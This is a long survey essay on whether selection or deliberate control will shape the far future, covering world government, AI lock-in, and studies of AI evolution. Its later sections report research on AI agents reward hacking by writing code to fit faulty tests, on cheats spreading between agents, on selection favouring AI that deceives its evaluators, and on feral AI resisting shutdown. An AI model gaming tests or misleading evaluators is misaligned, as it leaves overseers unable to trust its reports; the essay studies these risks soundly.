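Assadi and Bostrom think the long trend towards larger units of life and society might end in a world government, but Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. National elites might gradually hand power to global institutions, which today rely on weak incentives such as aid. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with nuclear power but can't use force. A new ideology might also unite the world. Such a change could be hard to predict, as few people in the year 600 could have foreseen the spread of Islam across the Middle East and North Africa.

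The other route to controlling selection is for one country to conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world production from about 1% to about 15%. A similar jump might take a country from 15% to 95%, although several countries might speed up together. The economic lead a conqueror needs depends on weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might conquer the world without being much richer than the others.

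**Strong coordination.** In the 1970s, fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya prevented overfishing without help from the state. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers caught cheats themselves. Globally, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

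Agreements are harder to make and keep when each side knows things the other doesn't, or can't trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by splitting the land 60 to 40, but the first country, strengthened by its new land, might come back for more. Assadi discusses remedies including large deposits that a cheating country would forfeit, better lie detectors, and robots that rivals build together to enforce their treaties.

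The robots would need software that both sides trust. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write warhead-detection software for arms inspectors, with code that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material register as a warhead, which would let a country take credit for dismantling fakes. Assadi concludes that nobody should be confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

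He also considers whether people's preferences might converge, since actors who want the same thing have less to bargain about. Some policy disagreements may come from disagreements about facts, which better evidence could settle. People might also converge on moral truths, if there are any, or find that their values agree after enough reflection. None of this would help against a locust, because it has no reason to make an agreement.

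If defence became strong enough in the future, a society could ignore its competitors and still control its own territory. The sea gave this kind of protection to foragers in the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Farming could support more people, but for thousands of years farmers could not reach the foragers by ship, and some of the islanders still live by hunting and gathering.

Space might provide this protection. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if star systems are easy enough to defend, whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely, unless they sell them or give them away. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. A society with uncompetitive values could then stop competing, like Christiano's patient agents. Assadi isn't sure,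 though, that people would give up enough present consumption to reach that point.

A defensive advantage removes Bostrom's reason for needing a singleton, because selection between powers can't eliminate a power that nobody can conquer. But it would not control selection within each power, so a secure country could still fill up with uploads that care only about copying themselves, unless it imposed something like Bostrom's taxes at home.

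### A lower bound and its assumption

Assadi uses the three barriers to estimate how likely an evolutionary future is. Writing G for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for strong defence, his formula is

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given no G or C)

Each probability assumes that the earlier barriers have failed, which matters because the failures may have a common cause. For example, distrust that prevents a world government from forming may also prevent treaties from being kept.

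Take some invented probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no lasting world government forms. Without one, there is a 60% chance that coordination also fails, and if both fail, a 50% chance that defence is not strong enough. Then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 15%. These figures assume that humans survive and keep control of their AI systems. If there were a 20% chance that they did not, the result would fall to 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12.

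The result is a minimum because a barrier can exist and still fail. If a world government formed but failed to restrain competition one time in five, and nothing else restrained it, that would add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the original 0.15.

Assadi aims to show that dismissing an evolutionary future requires some very confident beliefs, but the formula requires a little less confidence than this suggests. Someone who gave each of the three barriers an 80% chance of success, assuming the earlier ones had failed, would get a minimum probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%, for an evolutionary future. But that person would have to remain 80% confident in defence even after learning that humanity had failed at both government and coordination.

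The calculation also assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three barriers fail. Assadi presents this as a view one might take, and says only that it is hard to see what else could prevent one. Several earlier arguments suggest possibilities. If Christiano is right, patient agents could keep their original shares of the world throughout the competition and end up with something close to what they would have agreed on at the start. Selection might also be too slow to matter before the reachable galaxies run out. And competition might reward things that people would have chosen anyway.

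If any of these is possible, the formula needs a fourth factor to give a true lower bound: the probability that, once all three barriers have failed, competition leads to an outcome almost no one would have chosen. With an invented value of 0.7, the minimum becomes 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. Setting the factor near zero would be a mistake, though, because the farmers who spread across Europe had none of the three barriers, and their descendants got a world nobody had chosen.

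Ruling out an evolutionary future also doesn't prove that anyone will be in control. As Assadi points out, people who want to choose the future must know a great deal about the distant consequences of their actions. A well-coordinated world could still reach an unexpected outcome because its rulers made a bad prediction.

### Goals that outlast their founders

New technology could strengthen all three barriers. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any human job better or more cheaply than people, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't argue that anyone will or should build such institutions.

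Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises how such an institution might work. A power that dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever could train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then give the AGI control over the police and the army. It would store copies of the AGI in several places in case one is destroyed. The AGIs that do the daily work would keep learning, and their goals might drift, so the institution would reload the original from storage to check them. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution.

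Human institutions have never had a check like this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that laws and scriptures can survive for centuries because people copy the texts unchanged. Each generation still reinterprets them, whereas a stored mind could preserve the interpretation as well. The original would still have to judge situations its makers never imagined, so reloading it would guard against drift in its successors but not against mistakes it had made from the beginning.

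The plan also depends on giving an AGI the intended goals, which is hard. When one reader pointed this out, the reply was that *AGI and lock-in* is about what an advanced civilization could eventually do, and doesn't offer a way to solve the problem in limited time.

Two rival powers could use the same method to make a treaty permanent, if each could verify that the other's military AIs would obey it. Forethought thinks both might want this to avoid the losses of war. Such a treaty would give Assadi's second barrier the enforcement it usually lacks. If defence is strong enough, a world of many powers could become stable without any treaty.

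Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might even stabilise without much deliberate effort if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying, anyone could easily give an AI any goal, and AIs competed equally well whatever their goals. The last condition is the strategy-stealing assumption again. If it fails, some values will keep gaining influence at the expense of others until an institution stops this.

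Forethought describes other ways for values to last. Leaders who don't age could stay in power indefinitely, and so could digital copies of them. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, his copies could have filled every post in the government, the police and the army. People who prefer successors could choose exactly what those successors will want. A believer might alter his mind so that no evidence could weaken his faith.

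A Forethought essay argues that the upheavals of history don't rule out a lasting outcome, just as a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. The essay estimates, as a personal judgement, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, leaving most of the uncertainty in place. It attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

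The founders of a lasting institution would dominate the future by the test for control, even after their deaths, because different founding aims would have led to a different world. Their agents could be a tiny minority of all minds. Selection might still determine which kinds of worker or music were most common, but only within the limits the founders had set.

### Decay and aliens

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson objects that a government set up to stop evolution would work only until it met "grabby aliens", his term for civilizations that keep expanding and taking what they reach. He adds that it might also rot, clinging to its old values while its influence fell ever further below what it could have been.

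Hanson describes a kind of decline that error correction would not prevent. Assadi, summarising two of Hanson's other posts, notes that bodies age, and that firms, legal systems and software also seem to get worse over time. Competition deals with this by replacing old firms with new ones. A world government would have no competitor to replace it, so it may function badly for a very long time. The analogy doesn't show that decline is unavoidable. A government that understood the danger could let its departments or cities compete under rules it set, although it would have to keep the winners from taking over.

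Finnveden and colleagues also treat aliens as the main exception to their argument, since aliens could be more powerful than a human institution when the two first meet. Nobody knows how likely such a meeting is, but Forethought's essay puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50% if all life on Earth died out. If aliens are that common, a singleton that suppressed competition at home might meet neighbours that had never stopped competing. Selection would then act between civilizations, as it does between countries in Bostrom's argument.

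How much an encounter with aliens would matter to a singleton depends on when it happens and whether territory is easier to defend or to attack. A singleton that met aliens after a billion years would still have controlled its own region for all that time, and it could keep the region afterwards if defence is easier. If attack is easier, its best chance might be to grow as fast as possible from the start, even though it was created to avoid doing so.

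### Permanent tyranny

The features that would let a world government control selection would also make a bad one very hard to remove. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might reduce some risks while increasing the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explains why such a regime could last longer than any past dictatorship. Its rulers would see no freer or richer country to make them doubt their methods. With no foreign rivals to keep up with, they would not have to allow new ideas and could forbid all change, which is easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

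Forethought points out that a future dictator who could design his subjects could make people who sincerely approved of him, so he might not even need secret police. Past tyrannies have often fallen because a leader died, soldiers refused to obey or a foreign army invaded. Immortality, loyal machines and world government would remove all three possibilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly points out that a method that could permanently commit AI systems to respecting other countries could also commit them to malicious principles.

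Assadi therefore advises caution about promoting a world government and suggests coordination between separate powers may be more promising. He also questions how much anyone could achieve by trying. The stronger the evidence that competition shapes history regardless of what leaders decide, the less reason there is to expect a decision made now to change the outcome.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes making any new arrangements for global government explicitly temporary, and delaying decisions about who governs space. Later generations could then correct a bad constitution. But if a government expires after a century and no other replaces it, the competition starts again. And if settlers leave for distant galaxies before the next government takes over, it may never be able to catch them.

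## Whether AI systems are evolving replicators or designed agents

People design AI systems for particular purposes. They also copy the ones that do well, modify them and abandon the rest, which gives selection something to work on. The present debate about which process matters more began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues roughly as follows:

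1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems keep many features of earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of system spread faster than others.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI systems, and competition may make it stronger than people's efforts to direct them.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are easy to accept here. AI systems vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. Developers start from an earlier model, reuse its training data or imitate a rival's product, so features carry over from one system to another without biological reproduction. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Chrome.

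The individuals in this population are trained models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes training, which adjusts a single model and resembles an organism's development, from selection, which happens when people copy, modify or abandon trained models.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose most firms tell their AI agents never to break the law, but one firm tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. Those agents have more options, so they earn slightly more, and other firms copy them. With a 1% advantage per generation, they would grow from 1% of all agents to half in about 460 generations, or about 15 months if firms replaced their agents every day.

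Cooperation can also be an advantage, as Millidge argues, but Hendrycks doubts that AI systems far more capable than humans would gain much by cooperating with them.

Selection alone doesn't establish the last step, because a system can be common without being influential, as chickens are. To support that step, Hendrycks predicts that competition will push companies and armies to hand over more and more decisions to AI, though he allows that worldwide coordination could prevent this.

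### Dogs, wolves and AI systems

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selection among them will tend to favour selfishness. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most clearly Darwinian populations, copies are accurate but not perfect, features pass only from parents to offspring, and small changes accumulate. AI development is different because companies borrow freely from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch.

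For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is whether anyone does the selecting. Nobody chooses which wolves win a competition for food, but breeders choose which dogs reproduce. They have mostly chosen friendly, obedient animals, and a dog that attacks people is likely to die without offspring.

Wolves and dogs both satisfy Lewontin's conditions, so Hendrycks can say that natural selection shaped both. Boudry and Friederich object that his conclusion holds only when selection is blind. One could also call a cocker spaniel's genes selfish, since they produce floppy ears that lead people to breed the dogs and so copy the genes, but that kind of selfishness isn't dangerous.

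A population is domesticated, in their sense, if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this standard, but that doesn't make them safe. An army could keep full control of which weapons it builds and still select the most lethal ones. In a shorter post with the same title, Boudry (2025) adds that farm animals still have the instinct to protect themselves that they inherited from wild ancestors, despite thousands of years of breeding. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but they learn from text written by people, who have wild ancestors.

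Competition between companies need not undo domestication. Aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Legal settlements over the Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to the bankruptcy of the airline Pan Am. Unlike a plane crash, though, an AI system's faults may be hidden even from its designers. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders shaped their animals without knowing anything about genes. This answer has limits, because breeding for some traits can also bring in others that breeders don't check for. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that potato breeding has often produced poisonous plants.

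### How domestication could end

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money over many generations, selection would probably favour those that seek power and resist being switched off. Systems could go feral by accident, or because someone deliberately set up such a contest.

Escape alone would not make an AI system evolve, because a model that copies its own file makes exact copies (Hintze, 2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*). Hintze therefore built small language models that reproduce less exactly. Each one writes a short program that trains a successor to write the same program, and mistakes in the writing act as mutations. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring in each were exact copies, and the mistakes in the others broke the program. After Hintze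 added text with no function, a harmless mistake appeared in that text, and the model that carried it passed it on to all 20 of its offspring.

Selection improved these small models, but it also lowered their mutation rates. Unlike any organism, a language model can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, and then it stops evolving. Reproducing by teaching a successor takes too much computing to be practical for large models yet. Even for one of the smallest pre-trained models, it takes days of computing and passes on only part of the parent's knowledge.

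Humans might also let AI systems take over the design of their own successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that this would bring back blind selection, because an intelligent system would choose its successors with foresight. That seems right, but it doesn't leave humans in control. The AI systems would do the selecting, and their aims would explain the outcome.

### A market that nobody steered

A market can select among AI systems without anyone choosing the traits that spread. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* because both sides had argued mostly in the abstract. They gave 20 copies of one language model an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer, right or wrong. Whenever a copy went bankrupt, the researchers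 replaced it with a new one that used a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable copies. They did not tell the copies the rules or how they had performed.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy across ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost one unit. Agents first used about 309 tokens per answer, enough to bankrupt them in the fifth round. By the end they used 160, and only 10% of their answers were right. Instructions like "Silence is mandatory" had spread because agents save money by skipping their working, although they then usually get the sum wrong. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

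In a third set of runs, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy ended at 67%. Selection therefore explains the fall to 10%, but part of the rise to 94% may come from the rewriting, which seems to make instructions more elaborate.

These agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since the researchers controlled all copying, but they still acquired a trait that was not part of the payment rule. The researchers expected this because they knew that models calculate better when they write out their working. A firm that didn't know this could get the same result by accident when it cut its spending on tokens. But giving wrong answers is very different from seeking power, and a customer who checked the answers would stop paying.

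### Evolution on a tree of programs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a later stage, in which AI systems design their successors but people still decide how many copies to run. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible. A redesigned program may have little in common with its parent, and its descendants will almost never turn back into that parent. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, on which evolution moves only outwards. If program m is the parent of program n, then

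yₙ(t + 1) = Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ(t)

- yₘ(t) is the number of copies of the parent in generation t, and yₙ(t + 1) is the number of copies of its successor in the next generation.
- fₘ is the parent's fitness, meaning how much computing power people give to its descendants.
- Qₙₘ is the probability that the parent designs this particular successor.

People set the fitness, but the probabilities depend on how the programs work.

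A program's long-run success depends on what its descendants can design. Suppose program A gets three successors, but each of them and every later descendant gets only one. Program B and all its descendants get two each. A leads three to two in the first generation, but in the tenth A still has three descendants and B has 1,024. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A line with a lower exponent than its rival eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

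Average fitness can keep falling if each program designs a slightly worse successor and nothing else competes with it. To rule this out, Harris assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only identical copies of itself. A good design then survives even if its other successors are worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of programs can reach, and locked copies come to make up nearly the whole population.

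Fitness in the model is whatever people reward, which may not be what they want. Suppose a program can earn up to ten successors by being useful and up to two more by making evaluators think it is more useful than it is. Harris proves that selection will maximise both usefulness and deception if they evolve independently and their effects add up. An equally useful but honest program leaves ten successors for every twelve left by the deceptive one. If the two lines start at the same size, the honest one is about 1% as large as the other after 25 generations.

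This weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They say that an AI system would hide selfish motives from its breeders only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. In Harris's model, deception needs no motive, because it spreads when evaluators reward it by mistake. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that designers would go many generations without responding to deception. That is a good reply if the deception is crude, but a weaker one if it successfully fools the designers.

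Harris suggests rewarding programs for measured performance instead of human approval, though he accepts that they might still cheat on the measurements. He also notes that the AI systems in the model don't communicate, form alliances, respond to what people do or combine parts from different lines. A tree of descent describes today's AI development poorly because companies constantly borrow from one another. The model also can't represent systems that escape, because people set fitness throughout.

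A measurement can mislead even if nobody cheats. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares natural selection alone, selection combined with inherited learning, and agents that generate and test variants of themselves. If learning works well enough, the agents that test variants adapt fastest. But if they test against the wrong target, more testing only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

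Suppose seasons are wet or dry at random, and only individuals that prepared for the right kind reproduce. If 70% of seasons are wet, a line grows fastest in the long run when 70% of its members prepare for rain. If the agents' test rewards an even split instead, their line loses growth, on a logarithmic scale, of

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.08

per generation. A rival line with the right split, starting at 1% of the population, would typically need about 56 generations to reach half. In this case selection corrects the designers' mistake, because it acts on the real seasons and not on the test.

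### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that automatic measurements have problems too, because AI agents sometimes cheat on them. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent was given a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Even so, 7% of the agents who worked alone wrote code to fit the test.

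In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the code instead, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

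Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Every network contained one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison can't prove copying by itself, because the agents with cheating neighbours were not chosen at random. The team experiments are better evidence, because Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

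### Is the cheat a replicator?

A replicator must pass most of its features to its copies, and the cheat only partly meets this condition. Seeing the cheat made agents more likely to cheat, and some versions spread better than others. 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

However, in the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code. What passed between agents may have been a general method, or just the impression that cheating was allowed. Vaid found that 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without seeing an example, after reading one sentence that said code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents in a group may therefore be responding to the same circumstances rather than copying one another.

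The habit also didn't last, which makes the cheat a weak replicator at best. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those who had not. But when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

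Whether cheating spreads at all depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Its training may be part of the reason, which would support the view that AI systems are designed agents. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

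Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied clearer replicators, ideas that lead the AI agents who adopt them to pass them on. The researchers deliberately bred these ideas and followed them through chains of up to ten agents. In some chains, each agent put the idea in its own words, so the original message faded while the idea kept spreading just as well. Whoever wrote such a message would lose control of it while new versions of it kept spreading. The researchers consider the danger real but limited for now, because harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and a brief warning in an agent's instructions protects it almost completely.

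### From 25 rounds to the long run

Short experiments can detect strong selection, but not the slight advantages on which many arguments about the distant future depend. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, about two agents went bankrupt each round, so the population turned over only two and a half times in a whole run. With only 20 agents, chance would have hidden a 1% advantage. To study slower changes, biologists have followed bacteria for 10,000 generations.

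Running the same experiments for longer would still not test how designers respond. Pilgrim and colleagues kept the payment rule fixed for all 25 rounds, and Vaid did not retrain the models that cheated. Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on what people do when they notice an unwanted trait, such as changing the rule, retraining the model or withdrawing it. An experiment to test that argument would need designers who can intervene and traits that are hard for them to see.

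A brief period of selection could still matter for a very long time if someone then made its results permanent, which *AGI and lock-in* suggests a future institution could do. If selection had already favoured systems that mislead their evaluators, exact copying would preserve that tendency.

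## What each definition implies for the value of the future

Predicting that something will dominate the future doesn't imply that it should. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The surviving organisms would be fitter than mammals in a world with that plague, but that wouldn't make the plague good.

We can be glad that evolution produced us without trusting it with the future. People may find this harder to accept when they are the survivors. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, a podcast interview, Carlsmith illustrates the point with a story about fish. A small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which eats it. The middle-sized fish can be glad that this process produced it, but if it creates a big fish, it will be eaten too.

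Control doesn't guarantee a good result either, since a tyrant who gets exactly the world he wants may want a terrible one. Still, the two kinds of dominance bear on different questions, namely how good a future is and who could improve it. In the telescope world, if the copies are conscious, they have nearly all the happiness or misery. Suppose the owner's life is very good, and each copy's life is slightly worse than nothing, by a thousandth as much as hers is good. With a trillion copies, their combined misery outweighs her happiness a billion times over. The value of that world therefore depends mainly on the copies' lives, but improving it would require changing the owner's mind. If the copies compete and nobody owns them, their lives matter just as much, but there is no one to persuade.

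### Whether good futures need agents who aim at them

In his talk, Carlsmith assumes that the future will be good only if agents who are trying to make it good have some power. He says that this isn't obvious, though people often take it for granted. In a 2013 essay, Christiano argues for the stronger claim that the goodness of a world depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good. He expects altruists to be responsible for most of the value even if they control only 1% of the resources.

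We can work out what this claim requires. Let r be the value that other people create with a unit of resources, as a fraction of what altruists create with the same amount. Then

altruists' share of all value = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99r)

| Value others create per unit, compared with altruists (r) | Altruists' share of all value |
|---|---|
| The same | 1% |
| A tenth | 9% |
| A hundredth | 50% |
| A thousandth | 91% |

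Christiano's claim therefore holds only if deliberate effort is about a hundred times as productive as everything else people do. He thinks it might be, because self-interested people may make the world pleasant for themselves but have little reason to create as many new people as they could. The owner of a galaxy might keep it as a park for a thousand friends, while an altruist would fill it with trillions of happy people. Self-interested people also have little reason to make sure that the next generation is capable of enjoying life.

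This depends on Christiano's view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Someone who cares more about how well people live than how many there are would rate the two galaxies much closer in value, so r might be nearer 1/2 than 1/100.

The formula also assumes that what others create is at least slightly good. If they instead do harm, even harm only a little greater than 1% of the good that altruists do with the same resources, the total value falls below zero. Altruists with a small share of resources could therefore do most of the good in a future whose total value is still negative.

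Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It starts from the premise that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Reaching one of those futures without anyone aiming for it would be an extraordinary coincidence, unless something else explained it. Some results that no one aimed for do have such explanations. Flight evolved more than once because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and people who cared mainly about their own families' wealth have made the whole world much richer.

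Forethought doubts that anything similar would lead to a nearly ideal future. Any civilization will gather some knowledge, because knowledge is useful for almost every goal. But someone who reads only to be well informed will end up with far fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible. If knowledge is good in itself, people who value it only as a tool will produce too little of it. The best experiences might also be possible only for minds very unlike ours, just as a human can't know what it is like to be a bat. Self-interested people would then have no reason to create those experiences.

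These arguments give much more reason to doubt that an unplanned future will be close to the best possible than to think it would be bad. Forethought accepts that a world of self-interested people could be vastly better than today's.

A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that competition might reward goodness directly, because firms in a market succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets give people what they want only to the extent that they can pay. Two unconscious machines, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could trade to their mutual advantage in a booming economy. Someone who thinks it is good to satisfy whatever preferences exist might approve of that economy, but anyone who thinks value requires a conscious being would see no value in it.

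### Whether the agents in control would want the right things

If good futures do need agents who aim at them, the value of the future depends heavily on how many agents will. Forethought is sceptical that most people would come to agree on what is good, even with very capable AI advisers and plenty of time to think. Small differences between people's views could grow as they reflect for longer, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

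Today, people who think only pleasure matters and people who think it matters that everyone gets what they want both support curing diseases. Once the diseases are gone, the first group might want to put minds into a uniform state of bliss with hardly any desires. The second group would see almost no value in that.

Some philosophers think there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover. That would make agreement more likely, but it might not change what anyone does, because the truth could be so strange that people who learned it would not want to act on it. Carlsmith told ForeCast that selection could make this worse. Selection favours being right about mathematics because correct mathematics helps a civilization build better machines. But if being wrong about some branch of mathematics made people more powerful, strong enough selection would spread the error.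 Similarly, minds that knew what was good but cared about it a little less could displace minds that cared more.

Wealth might help, because people who already have everything they want for themselves lose little by giving the rest away. The evidence so far is discouraging. According to Forethought, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that return. Some selfish desires may also have no natural limit, such as a desire to keep collecting galaxies.

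Forethought is more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant life in the Milky Way, and a small group wants to fill as much space as possible with happy minds. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take all the other galaxies, and each would get almost everything it wanted.

This works because the majority is easy to satisfy, but it works badly between groups that each want all the resources for different purposes. Two people who want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1% of people were altruistic, altruists would make up about 10% of those whose wants keep growing with their resources. They would start with perhaps a tenth of the bargaining power within that group and might not gain much more by trading.

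Forethought's overall estimate is not far from Christiano's. Christiano expected a mixture of humanity's long-term aims to be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, judged by those values. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Convergence and Compromise*, once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. The essay's arguments led him to raise that to 5–10%. The two men's figures measure different things, and both are personal judgements, but neither man thinks that agents in control would by default produce a future close to the best possible one.

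Moral agreement would not be enough for a good future if nobody could act on it. Forethought lists a future shaped by evolutionary forces among the things that could prevent a good outcome even if nearly everyone held the same moral view.

### The value of a future that nobody chose

Bostrom's bleakest scenario is a rich and complex society with no one in it to benefit. A pure replicator might build such a society. *The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) defines a pure replicator as an intelligence that doesn't care how good or bad any experience feels, including its own, and spends everything it has on surviving and reproducing.

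Pure replicators need not be cruel, but they are indifferent to suffering. Suppose either of two minds could run a factory. One uses 100 units of energy and enjoys the work, and the other uses 99 and suffers. An altruist would use the extra unit to avoid the suffering. A pure replicator would choose the suffering mind to save 1% of the energy, but it would choose the happy mind if that one used 1% less.

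The value of the resulting world therefore depends on which minds do each job most efficiently. If pleasure were the best way to guide behaviour, pure replicators would fill the universe with bliss without meaning to. If only pain worked, they would fill it with misery, and if neither helped, there might be no experience at all. Gómez-Emilsson thinks it most likely that pleasure and pain would each be useful for some tasks. Both evidently helped our ancestors, but evolution could reach only a small range of possible brains, so this is weak evidence about what a fully optimised mind would need.

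He finds some encouragement in the present. Happy people tend to be more motivated and productive, and much of the economy sells pleasant experiences. The philosopher David Pearce, whom he quotes, expects parents who can choose their children's genes to choose cheerful temperaments. But all this evidence comes from a world where humans do the buying and choosing, and pure replicators would care about a child's temperament only for its effect on output.

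Carlsmith thinks even a world of locusts might be less bleak than people imagine. To spread through space against intelligent rivals, locusts would need excellent spaceships and a deep understanding of nature. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious. They might also keep changing and diversifying, like species in an ecosystem, and so avoid the sameness of a universe full of paperclips. He is less hopeful about beauty, since missiles and factories are highly functional but mostly not very beautiful. A conscious locust might also suffer. He suggests that people might feel about such a world as they do about wild nature, which some admire and others find horrifying.

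*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) predicts that selection among agents able to improve themselves would favour those that pursue intelligence for its own sake, and that these agents would probably not be friendly to humans. If this is right, the value of the long-run future depends largely on whether intelligence is valuable apart from its uses. Most people would probably also want to know whether the intelligent beings enjoyed their lives.

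Hanson is readier than most to accept strange descendants. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that our descendants will come to have very different values, and more power than we have, even if nobody builds AI. He asks whether it can matter so much that some of them come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he doesn't deny that robots could be dangerous or that their values matter, but he thinks worrying about how far their values differ from ours distracts from working out how to live in peace with powerful and unfamiliar creatures. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, he says he is wary of the global control needed to stop every team from creating descendants without approved values, though he would keep even that as an option.

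Carlsmith takes this wariness seriously in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, which examines Hanson's charge that people fear AI systems because they see them as alien. However, if human values would drift until our descendants filled the galaxy with something we would find worthless, Hanson's comparison would give us a reason to worry about our descendants as well as about machines. Living in peace with strangers would protect the people who are alive when the strangers arrive, but it wouldn't improve what the strangers do with the rest of the galaxy.

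Assadi takes a middle position. He notes that an evolutionary future need not be bad, since evolutionary processes produced much of today's world and it contains many good things. But he sees no reason to assume that fitness and goodness match perfectly. If they don't, competition could leave the future permanently and far worse than it might have been. The researcher Allan Dafoe calls this possibility value erosion.

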